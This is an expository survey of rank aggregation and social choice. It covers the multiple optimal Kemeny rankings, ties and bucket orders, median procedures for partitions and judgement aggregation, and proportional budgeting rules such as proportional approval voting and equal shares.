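In *Multiple linear ordering problem* (2025), Benito-Marimón, Martí and Martínez-Gavara counted the best rankings of the 50 real input–output tables in LOLIB, the standard test library. All 50 tables had more than one best ranking, as Fagiolo and colleagues report. Only 7 had fewer than 500, and 21 had more than 500,000. An earlier count, cited in *Developing a Ranking Problem Library (RPLIB) from a Data-Oriented Perspective* (Anderson, Tat and colleagues, 2022), found several best rankings for 98% of the same tables. LOLIB stores only one ranking for each table.

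These counts don't measure how much the rankings differ. If 19 separate pairs of neighbours in a ranking of 44 industries can be swapped without changing the score, there are 2^19 = 524,288 best rankings, yet any two of them agree on at least 927 of the 946 pairs. One industry with no flows produces only 44 best rankings, but it comes first in one and last in another. Fagiolo and colleagues cite evidence that some items change considerably in both position and relative order from one best ranking to another, but they don't report distances between the best rankings for the 50 tables.

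In an example from Cameron and colleagues, the choice among equally good rankings hardly matters. They compared ten American liberal arts colleges on five measures, such as selectivity and financial resources, and counted how many measures favoured each college in a pair. Six rankings are equally good. Each agrees with about 75% of the data, and any two differ on at most 3 of the 45 pairs. Williams is always first and Pomona second. Swarthmore can be third, fourth or fifth because it ties with both Haverford and Amherst, and Claremont and Carleton can take the last two places in either order.

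American football gives a worse result. For each National Football League season from 1970 to 2019, researchers looked for the rankings of the teams that contradicted the fewest regular-season games, and chose two that differed as much as possible. The regular-season results give no reason to prefer one over the other. The gap in playoff predictions was largest in 1999, when one ranking correctly predicted 82% of the games and the other 27%. The St. Louis Rams, who won the championship that season, were second among the playoff teams in one ranking and last in the other. In 1992 both rankings correctly predicted 64% of the playoff games.

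### Showing the spread

We can get a quick warning of this kind by finding the two best rankings that are furthest apart. Cameron and colleagues do this without listing all the others. Their integer programme contains two copies of the ordering variables, requires both to reach the optimal value, and minimises the number of pairs of items on which they agree. We have to solve the original problem first to find that optimal value. The two extremes may also be unlike most of the best rankings between them. The distance counts all pairs of items equally, so a large value could come entirely from disagreement about the bottom of the list.

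Anderson and colleagues propose a measure of disagreement among the best rankings that penalises disagreement more heavily near the top. In the data for the 2002 college basketball tournament, the best rankings largely agree about the leading teams and differ about the weakest. In 2008 there was more disagreement at the top. To test the measure, they built four artificial tables with the same number of best rankings and the same distance between the two most different ones, but with the disagreement in different parts of the list. Only the new measure distinguished the four tables.

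We can also report several rankings, but we must decide what makes a good selection. Suppose the best rankings lie along a line of length d and we want four of them. If we choose two near each end, their pairwise distances add up to almost 4d, while those of four evenly spaced rankings add up to only 10d/3. Maximising the sum can therefore select near-duplicates. Benito-Marimón and colleagues also tried maximising the smallest distance between any two selected rankings, which avoids this.

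Exact methods for such selections work only on small and medium-sized tables. Fagiolo and colleagues adapted two leading heuristics to keep a list of 5, 10 or 15 good rankings. A ranking with a better value always replaces a worse one, and when values are equal, the method drops the ranking most similar to another on the list. Without a proven optimum, nobody knows whether the listed rankings are the best. On a 300-row table that they examined closely, neither heuristic consistently returned the same list when run again.

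### Reducing the set to one ranking

Many users want a single ranking. Muravyov, Baranov and Emelyanova (2019), in *How to transform all multiple solutions of the Kemeny Ranking Problem*, sum each alternative's positions across all the Kemeny rankings and sort by the total, tying alternatives with equal totals. This is Borda's rule with the Kemeny rankings as ballots. They justify it by Young's theorem that only Borda's rule meets certain conditions for choosing winners. But those conditions concern the fair treatment of voters, and it isn't obvious why they should apply to the solutions of an optimisation problem. The method also requires a list of every Kemeny ranking, of which there may be millions, and the merged ranking may not be optimal. Anderson and colleagues avoid this last problem by reporting the optimal ranking closest to the average of all the optimal rankings.

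A second criterion can also break ties. Slater's rule ties three rankings for Condorcet's 60 voters, and comparing the margins can then select b, c, a. The second criterion should have its own justification, because it may determine who comes first. Cameron and colleagues mention one for comparing two economies, which selects the most similar pair of rankings from the best rankings for each. This prevents an arbitrary choice of rankings from making similar economies look different, but it also biases the comparison towards similarity. A close match shows that the tables are compatible with a common order, but they may fit very different orders equally well.

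Any method of breaking ties also gives up a property that helped single out Kemeny's rule. When two adjacent alternatives in a best ranking are tied with each other, Young and Levenglick's Condorcet condition requires the rule to keep the ranking with the two swapped as well.

### Is the answer a ranking or a set?

Chebotarev and Shamis define the outcome of an optimisation method as a set of rankings, but they require each ranking in the set to satisfy their axiom on its own. In their two-voter example, only one of Slater's three best rankings satisfies it.

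Benito-Marimón, Martínez-Gavara and Martí (2025), in *Alternate Optima in Combinatorial Optimization*, argue instead for studying the entire set of best rankings, since different ones can lead to different interpretations and decisions. Arrighi, Fernau and colleagues (2022), in *Diversity in Kemeny Rank Aggregation*, connect Kemeny's rule with work on diverse solutions, which is meant for problems where subjective judgement matters. In 1989, *Median linear orders* had already described a branch and bound method for computing every best ranking.

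The set of equally good rankings can contain information that the individual rankings lack. Ordering the alternatives by the sum of their positions in those three rankings gives the order that Chebotarev and Shamis wanted, although two of the three violate their axiom. Their objection still applies to anyone who computes and publishes only one best ranking, as most software encourages.

The choice between the two views should depend on how the result will be used. A committee filling one post needs a ranking it can defend to the losing candidate, even if another ranking was equally good. An economist who wants to know which industries supply which others can report the pairs on which all the best rankings agree and leave the rest open. For the ten colleges, the best rankings all agree on 42 of the 45 pairs.

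However, the set of best rankings does not measure statistical uncertainty, because it leaves out every ranking that is even one vote worse. In the earlier example with 24 voters, the Kemeny ranking is unique, so a report that listed only the best rankings would show no disagreement, even though a ranking that overrules only two more votes moves x from last place to first.

### Why allowing ties may not help

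It seems natural to allow ties between alternatives that the best rankings order differently. The result is a bucket order, a ranked list of groups whose members are tied. Ten alternatives have about 102 million bucket orders, compared with 3.6 million rankings without ties.

The usual distance between rankings that may contain ties is the Kemeny–Snell distance. For each pair x and y, a ranking gets the value 1 if it places x above y, 0 if it ties them and −1 if it places y above x. The distance between two rankings is the sum over all pairs of the absolute difference between their values. A pair adds 0 if the rankings agree on it, 1 if only one of them ties it, and 2 if they order it oppositely. Without ties, it is twice the Kendall tau distance.

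Suppose p voters prefer a to b, q prefer b to a, and t consider them equal. The penalty is then 2q + t for placing a above b, p + q for a tie, and 2p + t for placing b above a. If no voter reports a tie, the penalty for a tie is halfway between the penalties for the two orders, so it can't be lower than both. Romano and colleagues show that the same is true of whole rankings. If we replace a tied group with either some order of its members or the reverse of that order, the average penalty of the two resulting rankings equals the penalty of the ranking with the tie, so at least one of them is at least as good.

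When the ballots contain no ties, allowing ties in the result can add best results but cannot remove existing ones. For example, an even split between two alternatives has three best results instead of two. A cycle doesn't make a tie the best result. If three voters rank a, b, c, then b, c, a, then c, a, b, each of those rankings has a total distance of 8, while a three-way tie has 9. Merging the three rankings by adding up positions gives the three-way tie, which raises the total distance by one. Merging also raises it by one in an example from Muravyov and colleagues with five ballots and six alternatives, where the two Kemeny rankings have a total of 58 and the merged ranking has 59.

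### Describing the votes instead of following them

The optimal bucket order problem uses a different objective, which produces ties much more readily. It starts from a table that gives, for each ordered pair of alternatives, the fraction of voters who prefer the first to the second. A bucket order can be written as the same kind of table, with 1 if the first alternative ranks higher, 0 if it ranks lower and ½ if the two are tied. An optimal bucket order minimises the sum of absolute differences between its table and the voters' table.

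Romano and colleagues illustrate the contrast with 100 voters, of whom 51 prefer a to b and 49 prefer b to a:

| Result | Total Kemeny–Snell distance | Difference from the table of fractions |
|---|---|---|
| a above b | 98 | 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 |
| a and b tied | 100 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |
| b above a | 102 | 0.51 + 0.51 = 1.02 |

The Kemeny–Snell distance compares the result with each ballot and adds up the differences, so the larger group of voters wins. The bucket order problem averages the ballots first, and an average of 0.51 for a pair is much closer to ½ (a tie) than to 1 (a strict preference).

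For a single pair, the tie remains the better description until the majority reaches 75%. Among Condorcet's 60 voters, the three majorities are 55%, 70% and about 58%, so the optimal bucket order ties all three alternatives, even though 42 voters prefer b to c and only 18 disagree. It therefore treats a 70% majority the same as an even split. This may be a fair summary of a divided electorate, but it is of little use for making a decision.

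*A consensus set for the aggregation of partial rankings* (2025) replaces the single bucket order with a set of bucket orders and reports a significantly better fit in experiments. Some improvement is to be expected, because several rankings can match the data more flexibly than one.

### Pairs that every best result separates or ties

In 2026 Kawashima and Sukegawa published conditions that settle some pairs without a search. In their general problem, each pair x and y has three weights, one for placing x above y, one for placing y above x and one for a tie, and the best ranking has the largest total weight. Minimising the Kemeny–Snell distance is a special case in which the weights are the margin of x over y, the margin of y over x, and the number of voters who tie them.

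The conditions use a graph with an arrow from x to y if placing x above y has the largest of the pair's three weights. There are arrows in both directions if a tie has the largest weight or if exactly two weights share the maximum, and no arrow if all three weights are equal. The alternatives fall into components, which are groups whose members can all reach one another by following arrows.

- **Separated:** if x and y are in different components and there is an arrow from x to y, every best result places x above y.
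- **Tied:** call a component tie-dominant if, for every pair in it, the tie weighs at least as much as either order. Some best result ties all the members of every such component. If the tie weighs strictly more than both orders for a particular pair in the component, every best result ties that pair.

Their example has four alternatives:

| Pair | First above second | Second above first | Tied |
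|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| a, c | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| a, d | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| b, c | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| b, d | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| c, d | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Arrows run both ways between a and b because the tie has the largest weight. They also run both ways between c and d because two weights share the maximum. The other four arrows run from a and b to c and d. The components are therefore {a, b} and {c, d}, and every best result places both a and b above both c and d. Both components are tie-dominant. Every best result must tie a and b, since the tie has a weight of 3, which is more than 1. However, c and d may be tied or c may be above d, since both options have a weight of 2. There are therefore two best results, each with a total of 3 + 4 × 3 + 2 = 17.

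When the weights come from ballots, the condition for ties depends on voters who report ties. If 4 of 10 voters prefer a to b, 3 prefer b to a and 3 consider them equal, a tie has weight 3 and placing a above b has weight 4 − 3 = 1. With only these two alternatives, the best result is a tie. If no voter reports a tie, the tie has weight 0, which is less than any positive margin. An evenly split pair then has three equal weights and no arrow, so the condition never forces a tie, which agrees with what Romano and colleagues found.

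The condition for separating pairs is still useful with such ballots because it identifies pairs that have the same order in all the best results. It requires a direct arrow between the two options, since a chain of arrows is not always enough. Suppose x beats y, y beats z and z beats x by equal margins, x also beats w, and w ties with y and z. A chain leads from y through z and x to w, but the ranking x, w, y, z is as good as x, y, z, w. The condition also does not settle the order within a majority cycle, so a large cyclic component still requires the search methods of the previous section.

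## Choosing a set, schedule or network instead of a ranking

Allowing ties adds bucket orders to the list of possible results, but the method stays the same. We measure how far each possible result is from the ballots and choose the closest. The possible results can also be groupings, budgets, schedules or networks.

### The median procedure

A ranking is a set of ordered pairs, where (a, b) means a is above b. Other relations, such as "is similar to", are also sets of ordered pairs. The distance between two relations is the number of pairs in exactly one of them. For rankings, this is the Kemeny–Snell distance.

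In the median procedure, we choose the kind of relation we want, then find the relation of that kind with the smallest total distance to the inputs. *The median procedure in cluster analysis and social choice theory* (Barthélemy and Monjardet, 1981) reviews about 200 works on it. *Metric and latticial medians* (Monjardet, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2009) gives the general form, in which the inputs and the result can be relations of different kinds.

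If any relation is allowed, the problem is trivial. The best relation contains every ordered pair that more than half of the inputs contain. Pairs that exactly half contain are optional, so k of them give 2^k equally good results. If one of these relations is of the kind we want, it also solves the restricted problem.

With no restriction on the answer, we get the majority cycle for Condorcet's 60 voters. If we require a linear order, we get the Kemeny ranking, b, c, a. We could also accept a partial order, which may leave some pairs unranked. Each pair we include adds its margin to the score, so b, c, a scores 24 + 10 − 6 = 28. Ranking only b above c and leaving a unranked scores 24, so the best partial order is still b, c, a.

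The difficulty comes from transitivity. Wakabayashi proves in *Medians of Binary Relations* that, when the inputs can be any relations, finding a median is NP-hard if it must be a linear order, weak order, partial order or grouping into classes. Finding a median tournament is easy, because we can decide each pair separately.

### Grouping items into classes

A partition sorts items into unordered classes. In 1965 Régnier asked how to combine several partitions of the same items into one. The median procedure selects the partition that disagrees with the inputs on the fewest pairs. Two partitions disagree on a pair when one puts the two items together and the other separates them.

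Suppose we sort an apple, a cherry, a tomato and a radish by three criteria:

- **Colour:** all four are red, so they form one class.
- **Botany:** the apple, cherry and tomato are fruits, and the radish is a root.
- **Use:** the apple and cherry go into desserts, and the tomato and radish into salads.

| Pair | Criteria that join them | Criteria that separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, cherry | 3 | 0 |
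| Apple, tomato | 2 | 1 |
| Cherry, tomato | 2 | 1 |
| Tomato, radish | 2 | 1 |
| Apple, radish | 1 | 2 |
| Cherry, radish | 1 | 2 |

Most criteria group the apple with the tomato and the tomato with the radish, but separate the apple from the radish. No partition can do all three. Of the 15 partitions, the best groups the apple, cherry and tomato and leaves the radish alone, with 6 disagreements. Putting everything in one class gives 7, and so does sorting by use. The best partition overrules only the majority that joins the tomato and the radish.

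With a single input partition, the best result is that partition. With two, we can group items together exactly when both inputs do. *NP-hardness of the computation of a median equivalence relation in classification* (Hudry, 2012) proves that finding the best partition is NP-hard when the number of input partitions is unlimited.

The proof starts from a list of similar pairs, which may be inconsistent because x can be similar to y and y to z without x being similar to z. Křivánek and Morávek had proved in 1986 that finding the partition closest to such a list is NP-hard. Hudry turns each similar pair into two partitions, one that joins only that pair and one that joins everything. Both join the pair, and they cancel out on all other pairs, much like the two ballots in McGarvey's construction. Hudry then removes one of the partitions that join everything, which leaves a majority of one for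 joining each similar pair and a majority of one against joining any other pair. Ten items have 45 pairs, so they need at most 89 partitions.

In 2012, Hudry left open whether the problem is hard for some fixed number of partitions. Peters and Madarasi have since shown that the corresponding problem for rankings is hard with only three rankings.

### Yes-or-no questions with a constraint

Judgement aggregation is a more general framework that covers both rankings and partitions. Each voter answers a list of yes-or-no questions, and a constraint determines which combinations of answers are feasible. Each question can have a weight. The median rule chooses the feasible combination that agrees most with the voters' answers, counting each agreement in proportion to its question's weight.

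A court case illustrates why weights matter. Suppose a defendant is liable only if they were careless and caused the damage. One of three judges finds both, another finds only that the defendant was careless, and the third finds only that they caused the damage. The judges then decide by two to one on each point that the defendant was careless, caused the damage and is not liable, which is inconsistent with the rule for liability.

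If the question of liability has weight w and the other two have weight 1, holding the defendant liable has a total agreement of 4 + w. Denying liability and either carelessness or causation has a total agreement of 3 + 2w. The defendant is therefore liable if w < 1 and not liable if w > 1, with a tie at w = 1. Nehring and Pivato (2018), in *The median rule in judgement aggregation*, consider equal weights arbitrary in such cases because a conclusion has a different role from its premises.

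Boes, Colley and colleagues (2021), in *Collective Discrete Optimisation as Judgment Aggregation*, show that budgets, schedules and networks fit the same framework. Only the questions, weights and constraint change:

| Result | A yes means | Possible weight | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | a is above b | 1 | the answers are transitive |
| Partition | a and b are in the same class | 1 | the answers are transitive |
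| Budget | fund this project | its cost | the total cost is within the limit |
| Schedule | do job x before job y | duration of y | the jobs form one sequence |
| Spanning tree | build this link | its cost | every place is connected, without loops |

A spanning tree connects all the places in a network with as few links as possible. A schedule is a ranking of jobs, so the median rule for schedules is Kemeny's rule when the weights are equal.

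A budgeting rule has to decide how to count voters who do not approve a project, since they may oppose it or be indifferent to it. Rankings do not raise this question, because someone who denies that a is above b must think that b is above a. Suppose 40 of 100 voters approve a project and there is money left over. If the other 60 count as opponents, the median rule leaves the project out. Boes and colleagues count only approvals, so their version funds it.

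The choice of weights can also decide the result. Suppose a budget of 10 can pay for either one project that costs 10 and has 60 supporters, or two that each cost 5 and have 40 supporters. The two small projects win by 80 approvals to 60, but the large project wins by 600 to 400 if we multiply each project's approvals by its cost. Weighting by cost assumes that an expensive project benefits each supporter more than a cheap one, which may be false.

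### Three rules and four voters

Boes and colleagues compare three ways of choosing a feasible set. The sum rule maximises total approvals and is equivalent to the median rule. The ranked rule, which generalises Ranked Pairs, adds items from most to least popular and skips any that would make a feasible result impossible. The egalitarian rule makes the least satisfied voter as satisfied as possible.

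In their example, voter 1 approves all four projects, voter 2 approves projects 2, 3 and 4, voter 3 approves projects 3 and 4, and voter 4 approves only project 4. Three sets are feasible:

| Feasible set | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projects 1 and 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Projects 2 and 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Projects 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

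The sets {1, 4} and {2, 3} tie under the sum rule. The ranked rule selects project 4 first, skips 3 and 2 because neither can be combined with 4, and then adds 1. The egalitarian rule also selects {1, 4}, because it is the only set that gives every voter something.

The egalitarian result depends on how we measure satisfaction. If we count the approved projects that a voter misses, instead of those the voter gets, all three sets tie. Voter 1 approves four projects and misses two of them in every set, and nobody misses more than two. Switching counts makes no difference to the sum rule, because each voter's two counts add up to a fixed number. It also makes no difference to the egalitarian rule for complete schedules, where every voter gives the same number of yes answers.

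With a fifth voter who approved only project 2, the three rules would give different results. The sum rule would choose {2, 3} by 6 approvals to 5, and the ranked rule would still choose {1, 4}. The egalitarian rule would tie all three sets, because each would leave at least one voter without an approved project.

### Spanning trees by integer programming

An integer programme can handle all these problems if we can write the constraint as linear inequalities. For a spanning tree, Boes and colleagues use an imaginary flow. One place sends out a unit for every other place, and each of those keeps one unit. The flow can use only the links we build, so every place must be connected. Requiring one link fewer than the number of places then rules out loops.

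The tests of the method used 49 random networks with six to eight places, one for every possible number of links at each size. Each network had ten sets of preferences for 100 voters, and each set was turned into nine sets of ballots, with approval rates from 10% to 90%, for a total of 4,410 problems. The tests timed the sum rule, the egalitarian rule and a version of the sum rule that counts the voters who get at least one link they approve. They left out the ranked rule because it is quick to compute.

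The sum rule was generally the slowest, but the version counting voters with at least one link took longer when approvals were scarce and became faster as voters approved more links. The egalitarian rule slowed down as the networks grew, especially when approval rates were high. With nine or more places, some problems were still unsolved after 20 minutes. For the sum rule, these were problems where nearly every possible link was available and voters approved most of them.

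These times reflect the general formulation more than the sum rule. Without a budget limit, the sum rule selects the spanning tree whose links have the most approvals in total. We can find this tree almost instantly by adding links from most to least popular and skipping any that would close a loop. The integer programme still works when a budget limit or another constraint rules out this shortcut. The voters in the experiment approved links at random, so we can infer little from it about electorates divided into groups with opposed interests.

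### The case for the median rule

Nehring and Pivato justify the median rule with conditions that apply to all these problems. They start from supermajority efficiency, which compares two feasible results, x and y, by the majorities they follow. A rule must not choose y if, for every size, x follows at least as many majorities of that size or larger as y does, and for some size x follows more.

For Condorcet's 60 voters, this condition is enough to select b, c, a. That ranking follows majorities with margins of 24 and 10, while the other rankings that follow two majorities have margins of 24 and 6, or 10 and 6. The condition doesn't settle the earlier example with 24 voters, because the Ranked Pairs ranking follows the largest majority but the Kemeny ranking follows more majorities. The Ranked Pairs ranking, x, y, p, q, follows majorities with margins of 10, 8, 8 and 2, and the Kemeny ranking,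 y, p, q, x, follows majorities with margins of 8, 8, 6, 6 and 2.

Nehring and Pivato therefore apply the condition to several decisions at once, such as electing several committees under the same constraint. They also require continuity, which means an arbitrarily small change in the shares of voters holding each opinion cannot turn a losing result into a winning one. Any rule that satisfies both conditions must add up some increasing function of the margins, such as the squares discussed earlier. Adding reinforcement leaves only the median rule, if the questions have equal weight and voters can give sufficiently varied answers.

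For rankings, this theorem does not improve on Young and Levenglick's, because its conditions are mostly stronger. Its advantage is that it applies to more kinds of problems. Young and Levenglick rely on neutrality, which is a powerful condition for rankings because any two alternatives are interchangeable. The questions before a court usually aren't interchangeable, so neutrality rules out very little there.

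With unequal weights, the theorem needs further conditions on which results are feasible, and it fails when the only constraint is on the number of items. Suppose we can choose at most one of two projects, the first with weight 1 and a margin of 50%, and the second with weight 2 and a margin of 30%. The median rule compares 0.5 with 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 and chooses the second project. If we square the margins, we compare 0.5² = 0.25 with 2 × 0.3² = 0.18 and choose the first. Both rules satisfy all the conditions, because squaring the margins here has the same effect as changing the second weight from 2 to √2.

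Nehring and Pivato also question whether reinforcement is always reasonable. It suits a compromise between interests, where a result that is best for each of two groups should be best for both together. It is less convincing if votes are evidence about a fact. If one group is unanimous on a question and another is almost evenly split, the combined evidence differs from the evidence in either group, so it might support a different answer. For such cases they propose requiring that a given change of opinion in one part of the electorate have the same effect whatever the other voters think. Together with continuity, this condition implies reinforcement.

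### When the same voters always lose

Suppose a city can fund ten equally expensive projects. Of 100 voters, 60 approve the same ten projects in the north and 40 approve the same ten in the south. The median rule funds all ten northern projects and leaves the southern voters with nothing, since replacing any northern project with a southern one would lose 60 approvals and gain 40. A 51% bloc can likewise determine the whole ranking under Kemeny's rule, which motivated the squared Kemeny rule. This is harder to defend for a budget than for a ranking, because the city could easily divide the budget.

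Supermajority efficiency requires this outcome because it compares how many supporters each project has and ignores who they are. Suppose instead that every voter approved six northern and four southern projects, with each northern project still having 60 supporters and each southern one 40. Funding the ten northern projects would then give every voter six projects they approve. The totals are the same in both cases, so any rule that uses only the totals must treat them the same.

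Several rules use the individual ballots to avoid this problem. The egalitarian rule is one, and the rule that gives as many voters as possible at least one approved project is another. Proportional approval voting, which Thorvald Thiele proposed in 1895, counts a voter's first approved project as 1, the second as ½, the third as ⅓ and so on, then maximises the total. The method of equal shares divides the budget equally among the voters and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it from their shares. The table shows the results for the 60 and 40 voters, and for a city with 99 northern voters and one southern voter:

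| Rule | 60 north, 40 south | 99 north, 1 south |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10 north | 10 north |
| Egalitarian | 5 north, 5 south | 5 north, 5 south |
| At least one project each | any mix with both | any mix with both |
| Proportional approval voting | 6 north, 4 south | 10 north |
| Equal shares | 6 north, 4 south | 9 north, money for one unspent |

In the city with one southern voter, the egalitarian rule protects minorities too strongly, since it gives that voter half the budget. Guaranteeing everyone at least one project is too weak a goal, because it allows nine projects for 40 southern voters and one for 60 northern voters. Proportional approval voting and equal shares both divide that city's budget 6 to 4 in favour of the north. With 99 northern voters and one southern voter, equal shares leaves a tenth of the budget unspent, because the northern voters have enough money for 9.9 projects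 and the southern voter has enough for 0.1. A city using equal shares therefore needs another rule for spending the rest.

Proportional approval voting is still a discrete optimisation method. It satisfies reinforcement and continuity but not supermajority efficiency, because it funds four projects with 40 supporters ahead of four with 60. The choice between it and the median rule depends on whether we should judge projects by their own support or by what each voter gets overall.

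Finding an outcome that satisfies voters equally can also be computationally hard. *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* (2021) studies a rule that minimises differences in satisfaction between voters and proves that finding its result is complete for Theta-2-p, a class that also contains the Kemeny winner problem. When the questions are independent, even deciding whether some set of answers is equally far from every voter's is NP-hard. The median rule is trivial to compute in that case because it can follow the majority on every question.

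We can also keep the median rule and protect minorities through the constraint. Nehring and Pivato consider a university committee that must include a minimum number of members from each group of disciplines. If the groups do not overlap, the median rule fills each quota with that group's most popular candidates, then gives the remaining seats to the most popular candidates left. The city could similarly reserve four projects for the south. However, someone must choose the groups and quotas in advance, and a minority that doesn't match one of those groups gets no protection. Proportional approval voting and equal shares need no such list, because the ballots show which voters want the same projects.

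The objection is much weaker when the result must be a single answer to a factual question. A judge who is outvoted on whether the defendant caused the damage has no claim to a proportional share of the verdict. Nehring and Pivato similarly distinguish finding the most plausible view from finding the best compromise. Most budgets are compromises, so the case for proportional rules is strongest for budgets.
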